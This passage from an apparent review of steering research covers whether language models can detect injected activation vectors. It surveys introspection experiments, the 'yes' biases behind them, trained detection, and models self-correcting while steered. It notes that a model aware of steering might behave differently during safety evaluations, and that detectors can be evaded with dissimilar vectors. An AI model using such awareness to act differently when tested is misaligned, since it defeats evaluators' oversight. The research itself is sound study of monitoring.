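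Other work places prompting and steering somewhere between fully equivalent and completely separate. *Steer Like the LLM*, whose trained vectors could come close to a prompt's activations, presents its token-by-token measurements as complementary to the belief account. Zhu and Zhu found an exact match for a single attention head but do not claim one for a whole model generating text freely. They also leave open whether a brief intervention keeps its effect by changing a lasting, belief-like state inside the model or only through the words the model has already written.

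Prompting and steering can have the same effect on a particular behaviour, at least on average and at moderate strengths, while leaving the model in different internal states. Whether they count as the same kind of intervention depends on which of these one wants to explain. The belief equation may be enough to predict how often a model will answer "yes", but to learn which computation produced the answer, one has to examine the activations for prompts and steering separately.

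### From a steering result to a prompted one

If a steering vector makes a model behave in a certain way, the layers after it is applied can produce that behaviour from some activation. Ordinary text may never lead to a similar activation, so Mishra and colleagues are right that success with a vector does not imply that a prompt would succeed. Their theorem still leaves open that some prompt would work, since a different activation may lead to the same behaviour. The only way to find out is to try prompts, and a failed search is weak evidence that none would work because there are so many possible prompts.

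Steering's lack of a clear effect in Phi-4-mini also doesn't show that prompts could not have changed the model's behaviour, because the problem may have been the vectors.

The belief equation can relate prompting to steering once someone has measured both. Bigelow and colleagues held out each steering coefficient in turn, including zero, so one of their tests was to predict how a model responds to examples without steering. The equation predicted this from data on examples combined with vectors, some with coefficients only a few tenths from zero. Data on vectors alone would not allow this prediction, because with no examples in the prompt the equation reduces to $L=am+b$, which does not contain $\gamma$ or $\alpha$, the parameters that determine how much each example counts.

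## Can a model tell that a vector is steering it?

An instruction such as "Answer in formal English" stays in the context, where a reader can inspect it and the model can quote it. A steering vector adds no text to the context, so a model could detect it only through its effects inside the network or by reading what it has written under the vector's influence. As Rivera and Africa (2025) point out in *Steering Awareness*, safety evaluators often use steering as if the model could not detect it, and a model that could might behave differently during the test.

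Some models report an added vector more often than chance would explain, but without special training they usually miss it. Researchers disagree about whether the reports show that the models can access their own internal states.

### Injecting a known concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey told nine Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The "thoughts" were vectors for 50 random words. For "bread", Lindsey took the activation just before the answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported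 an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, the ordinary Claude models never claimed to detect one, though this result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, did no better than chance.

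Detection worked best when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the network, with a coefficient of 2 or 4. Opus 4.1 usually missed weaker vectors, while with stronger ones the injected concept dominated its answer. A strong vector for dust, for example, made it claim there was a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the vector was clearly affecting its answer, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

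A model could output "yes" for reasons that have little to do with access to its internal states. The table lists four, each with a test that can help rule it out.

| Possible reason for a "yes" | Test |
|---|---|
| The vector makes "yes" more likely for any question | Ask unrelated questions whose answer is no, or ask where the vector is |
| Saying "yes" makes it easier to mention the concept, which the vector favours | Let the model mention a concept whatever it answers |
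| The model has read its own odd output | Score only the first token, or remove the vector before asking |
| The model reacts to anything unusual, including unusual text | Make the prompt unusual and add no vector |

Lindsey ran two of these tests on Opus 4.1. The vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. When the prompt allowed the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

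### A bias towards "yes"

Smaller models failed the test with unrelated questions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and asked it either about an injected thought or about something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They measured how far the vector raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" just before the softmax. With the strongest vector at the first layer, the rise was 3.19 for the question about injection and 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999. The vector was pushing answers to both kinds of question towards "YES", which had made detection seem up to 97.3% accurate.

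Godet's post *Introspection or confusion?* reports the same pattern in Mistral 22B and several smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.999, using the question of whether 1+1=3. A general bias would produce this result, although an appendix to the paper presents it as evidence of real detection.

A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model locate a vector. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences, Llama identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger vector with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when they added the vector after about the tenth of the model's 32 layers.

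In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by allowing the answer "none". They labelled ten tokens, added a vector to one of them or to none, and scored only the first token of the answer. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of labels.

| Model | Correct position, with a vector | Correct "none", without a vector |
|---|---|---|
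| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. But Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that the models had already located well in separate trials, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

They also found that one or two "router" attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the token just after the steered one. Redirecting these heads' attention often changed the position the model reported. Other heads, in earlier layers, influence whether the model reports any position at all. Locating a vector may therefore require little more than attending to the cached entries it altered.

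In much larger models, bias explains only part of the effect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither reported one in the few dozen trials without a vector. The models showed little bias on simple factual questions, but more on questions closer to the original. At many layers, they were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this bias was low, Qwen under strong steering claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said "yes" to the original question more often than to any of these, which is some evidence that it detected the injection.

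*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another argument against bias as the whole explanation, though Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. Suppose a vector $v$ produced a "yes" only when its dot product with some direction $d$ exceeded a positive threshold. Then $-v$ could not also produce a "yes", because its dot product with $d$ would be negative. Macar and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B could detect and subtracting one concept's vector from the other's. In 23% of 1,000 pairs, the model reported an injection whichever way round they subtracted.

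They traced this to features that favour the answer "No" by default. These features are most active without steering, and a vector in either direction can suppress them. The mechanism is much weaker in the base model, which claimed to detect an injection in 42% of the trials that had none. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false reports became rare only after preference training.

The ordinary Gemma model also seems to report steering less often than it could. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 11% to 64% and false reports from 0% to 7%. Adding a trained vector throughout raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false reports, so one steering vector can make a model better at reporting others.

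### Asking after the vector has gone

Models sometimes infer from their own words that they are being steered. When a vector was injected into a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied an injection, then mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Lindsey did not count such cases as successes.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) excluded this explanation by steering Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so the vector's effects remained only in the KV cache. With a plain question, the vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the question followed a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the vector raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

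Answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. A vector may therefore push a model towards "yes" mainly when the model is uncertain, and the document could have worked partly by making the model less certain of "no". In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

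A model's layers can carry a signal that its output doesn't show. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the Qwen model and found a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. An experimenter who sampled only a few answers to the plain question would have missed it.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped steering at the end of the prompt. This had little effect on how often Qwen3 235B reported an injection, so the reports did not depend on steering while the model wrote. But the model named the concept much less often when the vector had been added in the middle or late layers.

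### What the model detects

Naming the injected concept correctly is weak evidence that a model detected it. Once a steered model has written "the injected thought is about", the vector makes the concept's name more likely to come next, which *Introspection or entropy?* calls *concept leakage*. This is an example of *causal bypassing*, which Morris and Plunkett define in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* as an intervention causing an accurate report without acting through the internal state the report describes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model choose the injected concept from a list of nine, and under the best prompt it was nearly always right about programming but never about cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that a vector could favour the matching option without the model recognising an injection.

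Their own results suggest that models detect a change without identifying its content. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers. One would expect this if the model first reports a change, then guesses, and the vector sometimes has time to steer the guess.

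In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether models detect a change to their activations or only that something is unusual. In one condition, they added no vector but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labelled these trials as injections too. The models may have chosen the closest available answer, since the only alternative was to report nothing. But when they could also choose "manipulation of the text", Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

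The KV cache experiments show the same vagueness. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told their model that someone had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, the model detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the model to represent something *about* its own state, and they note that even success in their three-way test would not establish this. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what "introspection" means. The practical finding for someone using a steering vector is that a model may detect an anomaly without identifying a vector as the cause or identifying what the vector encodes.

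### Training models to detect vectors

Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report and name injected concepts. The training data included trials with no vector, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B detected only 43% of vectors. None of the models reported a vector in the test trials that had none.

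In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 84% to 93% whether the vector was added to the first, middle or last token of the prompt, with false reports in 4% to 6% of trials without a vector. Depth in the network mattered more than token position. The detection rate was at least 95% for vectors added halfway through the network or later, but a model trained on vectors added a quarter of the way through falsely reported a vector in every trial without one.

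Strength mattered too. Gemma detected no vectors at a coefficient of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Rivera and Africa explain this sharp rise with a standard result about finding a signal in noise. Suppose that unsteered activations vary around a mean $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The best detector for a known vector $v$ computes

$$s=v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

and adding $\alpha v$ raises $s$ by $\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ standard deviations. Take $v=(3,1)$ and uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 0.25. The square root is then $\sqrt{9/9+1/0.25}$, or about 2.24. If the detector responds only when $s$ is at least three standard deviations above its mean, it catches 3% of vectors at $\alpha=0.5$, 22% at $\alpha=1$ and 93% at $\alpha=2$.

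Like such a detector, the trained model responded to particular directions. Its training vectors came from contrastive activation addition. It detected vectors from logistic regression, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors, 91% of the time. It detected principal components, which had a similarity of 0.29, 1% of the time. Someone could therefore evade detection by using a method that produces a dissimilar vector, provided that the vector still steers the model.

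Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards chosen wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after detection training. The rate rose from 21% to 35% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 14% to 40% in Gemma. This is partly because strong vectors often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent output did not count as the chosen wrong answer.

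The training also damaged the models even when no vector was applied. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, and the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 32B complied with rose from 1% to 23%. The experiment shows that a model can report a vector and still follow it, but not that detection itself makes models easier to steer.

### Correcting an answer while steered

A model can also recover from steering without being asked about it. Later layers sometimes partly correct for a constant vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recoveries that are visible in the text. They asked models how to do everyday things and added an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token of the answer. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while a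 feature for body positions was active. It wrote about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials.

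The model can restart without detecting the vector, because reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave an *unsteered* Llama the openings of such off-topic answers as if it had written them itself. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its corrections succeeded, so the vector made correcting harder.

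It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after restarting, since the vector is still active. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Selection may also contribute, because they took the restart cases from answers in which the second attempt had already scored higher than the first.

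When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.
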